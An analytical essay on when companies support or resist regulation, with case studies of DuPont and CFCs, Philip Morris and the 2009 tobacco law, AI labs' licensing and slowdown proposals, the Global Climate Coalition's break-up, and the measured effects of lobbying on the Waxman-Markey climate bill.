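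In Wilson's terms, a cause with diffuse beneficiaries gains a concentrated interest on its side. This can get a law passed, but the allies want different versions of it. Bootleggers want liquor stores closed on Sunday but don't want the police to crack down on illegal liquor. Once such an alliance forms, the important arguments tend to be about exemptions, deadlines and enforcement.

Yandle's idea is easy to overuse because nearly every law helps some business. Finding a company that gains from a rule doesn't prove that the company caused it, or that the moral argument for the rule is wrong.

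### DuPont's change of position

CFCs brought in roughly 2% of DuPont's revenue in the late 1980s, whereas lead additives had once brought in 40% of Ethyl's. DuPont could easily survive without CFCs, but it resisted giving them up for more than a decade.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. DuPont then had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont helped pay for research, asked the government to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. The company also warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, cites a 1975 trade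 magazine in which the company's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale".

Companies that bought CFCs began giving them up before Congress acted. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large brands followed. The US government then banned most CFC sprays, but many European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market as a result. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade CFC prices only kept up with inflation.

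By 1980 DuPont had identified several possible substitutes for CFCs. That year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped organize a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure to regulate soon eased, as new reports from the National Academy of Sciences predicted an ozone loss of only 2% to 4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, since few customers would pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

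In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence in June 1986 and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone. They recommended holding production at its current level, and senior managers agreed. In September, DuPont endorsed a United Nations agreement to limit emissions worldwide. The company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions. It said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, but that nobody had enough reason to produce them under existing market conditions and regulations.

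The Montreal Protocol, which countries signed a year later, required a 50% cut by the end of the century. DuPont supported it but continued to argue publicly that the science justified only a limit on production, not immediate cuts.

In early 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused. That March, a scientific panel reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. According to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont announced three weeks after the refusal that it would stop production as substitutes became available.

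### Profit, science and the threat of regulation

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and the factories for each one would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could afford. Customers would not object much to the higher price, because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they had no reason to switch unless governments restricted CFCs. A treaty would also bind European producers, who had gained from the earlier American ban.

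Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to scientific assessments and the prospect of international controls. DuPont's executives also credited science, and one later told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That is hard to believe of a large company unless its managers had settled the financial question two years earlier.

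Profit alone doesn't easily explain the timing. CFCs had been only marginally profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had known about the substitutes since 1980. If the prospect of higher prices had been enough, the company could have asked for a treaty in 1981, but it stopped its research instead. By 1986 the ozone hole had alarmed the public, CFC production was growing again, and the EPA was talking about an 85% cut. The company's environmental manager and the head of the Alliance both thought strict American rules were certain to come unless the industry acted.

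The treaty was much less certain. DuPont announced its new position before the first negotiating session, held in December 1986 (Bledsoe 1987, *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations*). Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalled in Senate testimony in 2005 that few gamblers would have bet on success. DuPont was therefore probably less worried about a treaty than about another American ban that left its foreign competitors free to sell.

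The evidence that science influenced DuPont is stronger for 1988. The chairman's refusal shows that the company did not yet want a complete phase-out, and the market for substitutes did not change in the next three weeks. The panel's report did change the scientific case, and one of DuPont's own scientists had served on the panel. But the report also made stricter rules much more likely, so it gave the company a commercial reason to act as well as a moral one.

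Substitutes made both decisions much cheaper, but their success was not guaranteed. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont was generally considered the leader but faced "intense competition" from foreign companies. Some customers needed no new chemical. Electronics manufacturers began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

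DuPont continued to resist deadlines it considered too early. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own deadline, citing new evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). By then it was also urging the EPA to move faster.

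### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The FDA first claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996. Philip Morris and other companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. By then Philip Morris was already preparing for regulation. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) analyzed about 1,000 industry documents to learn how cigarette companies tried to influence an FDA-commissioned report on less harmful tobacco products. They quote a 1999 Philip Morris presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" to answer any important questions that remained about reducing the harm from cigarettes.

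Philip Morris had several reasons to want a law. In 1996 it had begun an 11-year plan, Project Sunrise, to restore its reputation as a responsible business. A 1998 white paper by its lawyers proposed that adults would continue to accept the "inherent risks" of smoking, while the government would keep smokers informed about those risks and make sure that manufacturers did not add to them. Glantz and colleagues infer that the company hoped to shift liability and the duty to warn smokers onto the government. That is plausible, though the white paper is less explicit.

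Philip Morris also sold about half of all American cigarettes. Limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from a famous one, and competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Congress passed in June 2009, gave the FDA broad authority over tobacco products. The agency could set standards for ingredients, restrict marketing and require companies to reduce nicotine. The law also banned candy and fruit flavors in cigarettes, ordered large picture warnings on packs, and let states regulate cigarette advertising again.

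But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, and the flavor ban left out menthol. States could not set their own product standards, except for fire safety. Products not already on sale by February 15, 2007 needed the FDA's approval. This protected the best-selling brands from new competitors, some of which might have been less harmful.

Health groups knew the bill was a compromise. Many believed Congress would not pass anything Philip Morris opposed, and they had negotiated the main terms years earlier, when they expected Republicans to control the government for a long time. Without a law, no federal agency could have ordered companies to change what was in a cigarette. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would reduce smoking among minors by 11% within a decade.

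Glantz and colleagues reply that the 2008 election had made a stronger law possible. The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17, which suggests there were votes to spare. But some of the 79 senators in favor might have voted no if Philip Morris had opposed it.

The law's record since then partly supports both sides. The FDA gained new powers but used them slowly. At the end of 2024, American cigarette packs still had no picture warnings because companies had challenged them in court. The agency proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

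### AI companies and licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above some threshold of capability and should be able to withdraw a license if a company broke its safety rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen soon applied Yandle's terms to AI. The Baptists, in his account, were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were executives who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source competitors.

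OpenAI's later positions were less favorable to regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to keep systems like its own out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes much of the technology industry as fighting even this narrow bill "with all their might". In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous".

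This record fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep competitors out. If that were its motive, it should have wanted licensing more in 2025, when it faced more low-cost competition than in 2023. But in March 2025 it recommended that the US government ban models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Law Proofing the Future*. OpenAI cited Chinese state control, and the security concern may have been genuine, but a ban would also have removed a low-cost rival without burdening OpenAI.

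*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines what capture of AI policy would look like. The researchers conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to limit competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

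The argument about commercial success is weaker now that the leading labs sell their models to enormous numbers of customers. The argument about training costs still applies to companies that want to build the most capable models, but it applies less to companies that adapt open models cheaply. The cost of a license could matter a lot to that second group.

The experts suggested several reasons a company might support regulation. Some may care about public safety. Others may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Most of those interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's business. Andreessen's firm, for example, invests in start-ups that a license requirement might burden.

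Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, worry that voluntary safety measures could take the place of law. Several frontier labs have promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they present these tests as rigorous enough for the promises to be relied on. Yet OpenAI called the science of risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that its immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

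A company could believe, without contradiction, that its tests are useful and that fixing them in law would be a mistake. Amodei was commenting on SB 1047, and Anthropic later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yew and Judge show how voluntary measures could delay legislation, but not that legislators held back because of them. A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), has a similar limit because it draws on news stories, which are better evidence of what companies attempted than of what they achieved. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture in coverage of major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary.

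Who a rule applies to can matter as much as how strict it is. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that AI developers wanted rules for particular uses of AI, which would fall on the businesses that adapt an AI model rather than on its developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds, using a mathematical model, that weak rules on the adapting businesses alone can make the final product less safe than no rules would. It also finds that suitable standards for both developers and adapting businesses can improve safety and performance, because each can count on the other to do its share.

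### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing the automation of AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

Amodei proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A lab that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

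Sacks has a reasonable case. Large labs already assess risks and test their models, so a law requiring both would cost them relatively little. A smaller lab trying to reach the frontier would face much the same paperwork with less revenue to pay for it. The large labs would also supply much of the expertise behind the rules, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that capture can happen without corruption. Regulators who depend on a few labs for information may come to see the problem as those labs do.

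The waiting period is harder to explain this way. It would most hurt the lab with the strongest model, since that lab would gain the most from using it immediately. Competitors could use the time to catch up. Government power to block training would also put a leading lab's largest investments at risk.

The labs may instead want to slow down but fear doing so alone. Each would lose customers and researchers to competitors if it waited 90 days, while a law would make them all wait. Such a law would benefit the labs and could also benefit the public. The employees' letter is some evidence that the concern is sincere, because many AI employees own shares in their companies and could lose money from a slowdown. It is not evidence of what their employers will support once Congress writes a bill.

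A proposal cannot yet be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because it has not moved any regulation away from the public interest. Even if Congress passed the plan word for word, that would not prove capture. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a rule may match a group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator.

### Tests of costly support

The terms a company asks for, including who would be exempt, are easier to judge than its motives. The 2009 tobacco law spared existing cigarettes from the approval that new ones needed, which favored Philip Morris. Altman's licensing proposal would have applied to OpenAI and spared less capable systems, much like the version of the earlier example in which the large firm loses. Amodei's plan also targets the frontier, but its effect depends heavily on which labs Congress decides to cover. If the law included labs just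 behind the leaders, the cost of compliance could protect Anthropic from them.

It also matters who pays for regulation. Tobacco companies fund the FDA's work on tobacco through fees based on market share, so Philip Morris pays the most, but all its competitors pay too. They can pass the cost on to smokers, as they did after the 1998 settlement. AI companies would find it harder to pass on the cost of a 90-day wait, because customers will not pay extra for a model that arrives late.

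A company's support for regulation is more convincing when it makes a sacrifice before the law requires one. DuPont's 1988 pledge went further than the Montreal Protocol, though only as substitutes became available. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The benefit may be small, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a few days later that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic might also have needed to do some of the security work anyway. Still, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company whose competitors have not promised to wait.

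Political spending is similar evidence, since AI companies and their investors now fund rival super PACs, some of which favor regulation. But it is easy for a company to support regulation in general when there is no bill to vote on. OpenAI, for example, supported licensing in principle and then opposed SB 1047.

DuPont resisted a proposed rule that threatened what it planned to sell next. It had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs too, DuPont told Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and by 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs.

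For Anthropic, the equivalent is the waiting period, because it would delay models the company has not yet built. If Congress drops the waiting period but keeps the testing requirements, and Anthropic still supports the bill just as strongly, Sacks's accusation will be easier to believe.

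## How industry coalitions break up, and what follows

In July 1989, less than three years after DuPont endorsed a treaty on CFCs, one of its representatives told Congress that the evidence on climate change did not yet justify action. He was speaking for the Global Climate Coalition, a new group of companies and trade associations that opposed mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. In 2007 DuPont helped launch another coalition, which asked Congress to require such cuts.

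Campaigners usually celebrate when a company leaves an industry coalition, because a divided industry should be easier to regulate. The refiners' split over lead in 1982 supports that view. But companies may also leave because the coalition has already won and they no longer need it.

### Why firms join and why they leave

A coalition spreads the cost of lobbying and research over many firms. It also gives legislators one message from firms that might otherwise contradict each other, and makes each firm less publicly tied to the coalition's positions. A carmaker, for example, can advertise its cleaner engines while a coalition with a bland name disputes the science.

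A coalition gives its members less cover once campaigners publicize its membership list and customers, employees or investors start to object. A member may also develop a substitute product, as DuPont did, or worry that plaintiffs will quote the coalition's statements in court. Sometimes the other side offers one firm a better deal than it could get with the group.

A company can lose little by leaving a lobbying coalition, because it still benefits from the coalition's victories. Suppose a treaty would cost a power company $500 million, and a coalition lowers the treaty's chances of adoption by ten percentage points, which is worth $50 million to the company. If the company leaves and the coalition still lowers the chances by 9.8 points, the company loses only $1 million. It will leave if membership does more than $1 million of damage to its reputation, even though it still wants the treaty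 to fail. Once the treaty is almost certain to fail anyway, even slight embarrassment is enough reason to leave.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the Senate about global warming. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), a history of the coalition, reports that it grew from 16 organizations to 79 in two years. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of the members on average, and oil and gas only 15%, although the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies from the start.

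Membership was cheap, with dues ranging from $2,500 to $10,000 in 1994. The coalition's recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 was $8.3 million. This understates what the coalition and its allies spent, because an allied group ran a $13 million advertising campaign in 1997 that the coalition could not have afforded alone.

The first of the four main activities Brulle identifies was disputing climate science. In December 1995 the coalition's own scientists told it in a memo that virtually all the arguments of climate skeptics were false. The next year it still joined a public attack on Benjamin Santer, the lead author of a chapter in a United Nations report that found a human influence on the climate. Governments endorsed the report anyway, and a former official of the UN panel called the attack "totally ineffective".

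The coalition also commissioned economic studies. One from 1989 calculated that cutting emissions by 20% would raise the cost of power by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Paul Bernstein, who worked on several of the studies, later said he and his colleagues had deliberately not examined the full cost of doing nothing.

The coalition's public relations firm placed articles and recruited local business leaders to speak in important congressional districts. Advertisements in 1997 argued that a climate treaty was unfair because it would exempt developing countries. The coalition also lobbied Congress, the White House and the international negotiations, sending 25 people to the 1995 climate talks in Berlin.

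The industry coalition against binding climate limits got most of what it wanted. The 1992 climate treaty contained no binding cuts, and President Clinton's 1993 climate plan was voluntary. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol that December, and the United States signed it in November 1998. But Clinton never sent it to the Senate for approval, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in March 2001.

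It is harder to say how much of this the coalition caused. Its chairman, William O'Keefe, told van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies (2001), in *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?*, that the two senators had asked it to build support for the resolution. But the resolution passed 95 to 0, so it probably had plenty of votes already, and labor unions and farm groups also opposed binding cuts. According to notes for a June 2001 meeting between the coalition and Bush administration officials, the president rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". Officials often flatter visitors, so this is only modest evidence of the coalition's influence.

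### Who left, and when

BP left before the Byrd-Hagel vote, and the other well-known companies left after it.

| Company | Left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| BP | October 1996 | The risk of climate change was too serious to ignore (explained in May 1997) |
| Shell | April 1998 | "Irreconcilable" differences over the Kyoto targets |
| Ford | December 1999 | Membership made its environmental goals less credible |
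| DaimlerChrysler | Early 2000 | Preferred to speak for itself or through broader groups |
| Texaco | Early 2000 | Much the same as DaimlerChrysler |
| General Motors | Early 2000 | Wanted "more of a global focus" |

BP's chief executive, John Browne, explained its new position in a speech at Stanford University. He accepted that most leading scientists saw a human influence on the climate, and said BP hoped to reach $1 billion in solar sales within a decade. "He's out of the church," an unnamed industry figure told the Los Angeles Times (*Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*). In *A fractured future* (2013), Browne recalled that BP's own scientists and engineers had asked why the company was trying to ignore the evidence.

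Where a company was based also mattered. BP and Shell faced more public concern in Europe than their American competitors did at home, and a BP adviser told van den Hove and colleagues that pressure from governments was one reason for the change. A manager at ExxonMobil, which stayed in the coalition, answered "No" when the researchers asked whether the company's position on climate change was affecting its business.

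Shell's break with the Global Climate Coalition involved a real disagreement about policy, since Shell supported the Kyoto targets, which the coalition rejected. Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (1998) reported that the company had written to the coalition about this disagreement after the Kyoto conference.

Ford's departure changed much less. Ford was the first member of the coalition's board to leave (Bradsher, 1999, *Ford Announces Its Withdrawal From Global Climate Coalition*), but it still opposed the Kyoto Protocol. The Global Climate Coalition (1999) replied that its position and Ford's "remain identical". Dunn (*Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*) found that all five companies that left between December 1999 and March 2000 seemed to have kept their existing positions. The fifth was Southern Company, the largest American electric utility. A manager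 at TotalFinaElf, an oil company that had never joined, said some firms had gained a lot of good publicity by "conspicuously leaving".

These later departures fit the power company example. By 1998 the coalition was struggling to raise money for another campaign, because most members thought the Senate had already blocked the treaty. One of its officials told Brulle that after Kyoto many American firms "turned their attention elsewhere". In March 2000 the coalition reorganized as a group of trade associations, so individual companies no longer appeared on its membership list. In January 2002, ten months after Bush withdrew from Kyoto, it announced that it had disbanded.

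Shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action made membership embarrassing and pushed companies to leave. If these efforts had succeeded in 1996, they might have weakened the coalition badly. By 2000, companies could satisfy their critics by leaving and still avoid the treaty.

### Liggett and the end of the Tobacco Institute

Environmentalists compared BP's break with the oil industry in 1997 to Liggett's break with the tobacco industry two months earlier. Liggett had only about 2% of the American cigarette market, but its departure did more damage than BP's, even though BP was then one of the four largest oil companies.

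In March 1996 Liggett became the first cigarette company to settle lawsuits over smoking and health, making deals with five states and with the lawyers in a national class action. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, was then trying to force changes at RJR Nabisco, the parent company of R.J. Reynolds. A settlement that could also cover a merger partner gave him something to offer RJR Nabisco's shareholders. Liggett was also too small to keep paying for a legal defense like Philip Morris's.

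A year later, Liggett extended its settlement to a total of 22 states. It admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and that the industry had aimed its marketing at minors. It promised the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years, but those profits were small. The states gained more from its promise to let employees testify and to hand over documents, including notes from meetings with other companies' lawyers. The other companies went to court to keep these joint records secret.

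Three months after that, the rest of the industry agreed to the $368.5 billion proposal that later failed in Congress. Liggett's cooperation contributed to this by giving the states a witness from inside the industry and making the other companies' denials harder to defend in front of a jury. There were other pressures too, since most states were suing by then and the Brown & Williamson documents were already public.

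Liggett also received a lasting reward. Under the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, it owes nothing on its cigarettes unless its market share exceeds about 1.65%. Its larger competitors pay on every pack, so it can charge less than they do.

BP gave its opponents no comparable help. It kept its internal files private and remained a member of the American Petroleum Institute, which continued to fight the Kyoto Protocol. BP's speech was useful to campaigners, but nobody could use it to make Exxon pay damages. Among AI companies too, a firm that testifies or shares records would matter more than one that only leaves a trade group.

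The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group since 1958, closed because the states demanded it in the 1998 settlement, not because it had achieved its aims or lost its members' support. The states also demanded the closure of the Council for Tobacco Research, the successor to the research committee of 1954. The companies agreed to these terms by contract, but state courts approved the settlement and could enforce it. Judge Kessler's 2006 order in the federal racketeering case also barred the companies from re-creating either organization.

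The closures removed two organizations that had spread doubt for decades, but the companies could still lobby. The settlement let them form new trade associations under state supervision, and barred them only from opposing certain kinds of laws, such as limits on young people's access to tobacco. Each large company also had its own lobbyists. Philip Morris later supported the 2009 tobacco law, while its main competitors opposed it. A shared lobbying group might have made that split harder to sustain, but the companies' interests differed so much that it might have happened anyway.

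### When companies changed sides on climate

The clearest test of whether division weakens the fossil fuel industry came in 2009. In 2007, ten companies and four environmental groups had formed the US Climate Action Partnership to ask for mandatory limits on emissions. BP, DuPont and General Electric were founding members, and ConocoPhillips and Shell joined later. Three carmakers that had once belonged to the Global Climate Coalition also joined (Environmental Defense Fund, *U.S. Climate Action Partnership Doubles, More CEOs Call for Cap on Carbon*, 2007; NRDC, *Ford and Chrysler Join Call for Global Warming Cap*, 2007).

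The partnership wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. It published a detailed plan in January 2009, and Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey used it as a basis for their climate bill. The House passed the bill that June by 219 votes to 212. The support of large companies may well have been decisive with a margin that small.

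While in the partnership, the oil companies BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell also paid dues to the American Petroleum Institute, which organized rallies against the bill in the summer of 2009, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). A company that belongs to both groups can influence the bill while it might pass and still benefit if it fails.

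The partnership then lost members over the terms of the deal. The bill's sponsors gave coal generous concessions to win votes from coal states. Power Magazine's *Three Firms Quit USCAP* reported that refiners were to receive only 2% of the free permits, which the oil industry said would cover about half of the emissions from refining. In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar announced that they were leaving. ConocoPhillips (2010) complained that the proposals penalized American refineries and ignored natural gas, of which it was a major producer. In AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010), a BP spokesman said that the favors to coal would keep demand for gas flat or reduce it.

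These departures probably hurt the bill, but it was already in trouble. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader abandoned it because no version could get the 60 votes needed. Skocpol (2013) argues in *Naming the Problem* that environmental groups relied too heavily on bargains with business leaders and lacked a broad movement to counter the conservative Tea Party protests. Republican senators who had once supported limits on carbon now refused to vote for them, regardless of what large companies wanted.

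Eric Pooley disagreed in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. Pooley was a journalist who had joined the Environmental Defense Fund, which helped found the partnership. He argued that the partnership had broken business's "de facto veto" over climate legislation and was the main reason the bill passed the House. He wrote that it was never supposed to win over the Senate alone, and that the other allies campaigners had counted on proved weaker than hoped.

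Pooley was defending his employer's strategy, but the two accounts are compatible. Dividing the industry seems to have got the bill further than any earlier one, but not far enough to become law. By 2010 opposition to the bill had a base in the Republican Party that did not depend on a united business lobby.

### How much did lobbying change the odds?

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how lobbying affected the Waxman-Markey bill. Companies and other groups had spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode began with the official lobbying records, which listed who had lobbied on the bill and how much they had spent.

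Next they estimated what each company stood to gain or lose, without relying on its public statements. They compared its share price with a prediction market where people bet on whether cap-and-trade would become law. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the bill passes rises from 40 to 50 cents, and a steel company's shares fall by 0.5% more than the market as a whole. A ten-point increase in the bill's probability has cost the company 0.5% of its value, so going from no chance to certainty would cost it about 5%. Repeating this comparison over many trading days gives an estimate for each company.

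Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, whether they expected to gain or lose. Using a model in which firms compete to influence the outcome, Meng and Rode concluded that lobbying by expected losers had been more effective than lobbying by expected winners. Overall, lobbying lowered the bill's chances of passing from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode drew on earlier research that valued the climate damage the bill would have prevented at $467 billion, so the drop of 13 percentage points amounted to an expected loss of about $60 billion.

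The expected winners lost even though they outspent the expected losers, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode works. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, that the expected losers may have been better organized or better informed, but the researchers could not tell from their data which explanation was right. It may also have helped the expected losers that they only had to stop a bill, which is usually easier than passing one.

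The 13-point figure depends heavily on the model. Nobody can observe the 55% chance the bill would have had without lobbying, and Meng and Rode did not trace which senators changed their minds. An abstract listed by Rode, apparently of an earlier version, gives estimates of up to 12 points and $45 billion for the effect, and more than 400% for companies' average return on lobbying. If returns were that high, it would be strange that companies did not spend far more, as Ansolabehere and colleagues pointed out about political money in general.

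The share-price method also works only for companies listed on the stock market. Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* could only partly estimate the costs to unlisted firms such as Koch Industries, whose owners were among the leading opponents of carbon limits. Federal lobbying records don't count rallies and advertising, which the oil industry used heavily in 2009. These omissions probably make the total effect of the industry's opposition look smaller than it was.

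The study does not test what would have happened if the industry had stayed united, but one of its results is relevant. Meng and Rode count Ford, which had joined the partnership in 2007, among the expected losers. Ford may have supported a climate law because it expected one to pass and wanted a say in the terms. A company that supports a bill for that reason may stop once the bill starts to fail.

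Meng and Rode suggest giving more free permits to the companies most likely to fight a bill. This could work, but a cap limits the number of permits, so giving more to one industry leaves fewer for others or less revenue for the government. Waxman and Markey had already tried something similar with coal, and it helped drive the oil companies away.

### Fossil fuel lobbying in 2025 and 2026

European oil companies kept leaving trade groups after 2010. Shell left a refiners' association in 2019 over climate policy but stayed in the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to SEJ's *Shell Quits Trade Group Over Climate-Change Positions*. *BP releases trade associations report ensuring alignment on climate change* (Parian, 2020) reported that BP left three associations in 2020. In 2025 BP changed direction again, raising its planned spending on oil and gas to about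 $10 billion a year and cutting its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year.

At the United Nations climate talks in Brazil in November 2025, a coalition of campaign groups called Kick Big Polluters Out counted more than 1,600 fossil fuel lobbyists, or about one in 25 attendees. More than 80 countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final agreement did not mention those fuels. The count is evidence of access but little evidence of influence, because several oil-exporting governments would have blocked such a plan anyway.

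A tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 favored the oil and gas industry. It ended tax credits for wind and solar power early, required more sales of oil and gas leases on federal land, and postponed a fee on methane emissions for ten years. The president of the American Petroleum Institute told CNBC that the law included almost all of his group's priorities. Republicans had their own reasons to pass it, so this overlap does not prove that lobbying produced the law.

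In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency went further than the institute had asked and revoked its own 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars. The institute had supported revoking the finding for vehicles but not for stationary sources such as power plants. One likely reason for this distinction is oil companies' exposure to lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a climate suit against power companies because Congress had given the agency authority over their emissions. If the agency has no such authority, oil companies lose a useful argument against the cities and states now suing them.

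Exxon, once a leading member of the Global Climate Coalition, also asked for a smaller retreat from climate policy than the administration delivered. In November 2024 its chief executive urged Donald Trump to keep the United States in the Paris climate agreement, but the country left in January 2026. The oil industry helped build the Republican opposition to climate policy, but the party no longer needs the industry's agreement to act on that opposition. Even if the largest oil companies began to support climate policy, they would still have to persuade the politicians they once supported.

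## Governments that depend on the revenue

A government that earns money from a product has its own reason to protect it, even if the industry doesn't lobby. In April 2003, less than five years after the states settled their lawsuits against the cigarette companies, 37 state attorneys general asked an Illinois judge to be more lenient with Philip Morris because they feared the company would miss a payment to their states.

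### How a treasury gets a stake

Most governments that earn money from cigarettes do so through an excise tax, a tax on each unit of a particular product. They usually defend the tax as a way to reduce smoking, which it does, but they also collect money from every pack people still buy.

Suppose smokers in a state buy 100 million packs a year at $8, of which $2 is state tax. The state adds another dollar of tax and the price rises to $9. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically reduces cigarette sales by about 4%, so sales here fall by about 5%.

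| | Tax of $2 a pack | Tax of $3 a pack |
|---|---|---|
| Packs sold | 100 million | 95 million |
| Tax revenue | $200 million | $285 million |
| Revenue lost if sales then fall by 10% | $20 million | $28.5 million |

The health department and the treasury both like a tobacco tax increase. They may disagree about a campaign that helps smokers quit, because it reduces sales without bringing in any money, and the treasury loses more revenue on each lost sale when the tax is higher. Lower medical costs may eventually make up for the loss, but the savings come years later and often in someone else's budget.

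A government can also own the company and collect dividends, or own the oil underground and charge a royalty on each barrel. It can borrow a lump sum from investors now and repay them with future revenue. Politicians also benefit from an industry that speeds up economic growth, because voters tend to reward them for it, even when little of the money reaches the treasury. Governments depend less on a particular industry for growth than for revenue, since workers and investors who leave a restricted industry can often work or invest elsewhere.

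### Settlement bonds and the Illinois appeal

The states' 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies works much like an excise tax, because the companies pay less when they sell fewer cigarettes. If sales are 10% below their 1997 level, the basic payment falls by 9.8%, but an inflation adjustment raises it by at least 3% a year. American cigarette sales have fallen by more than half since 1998, and the states have received less than the $206 billion they first expected.

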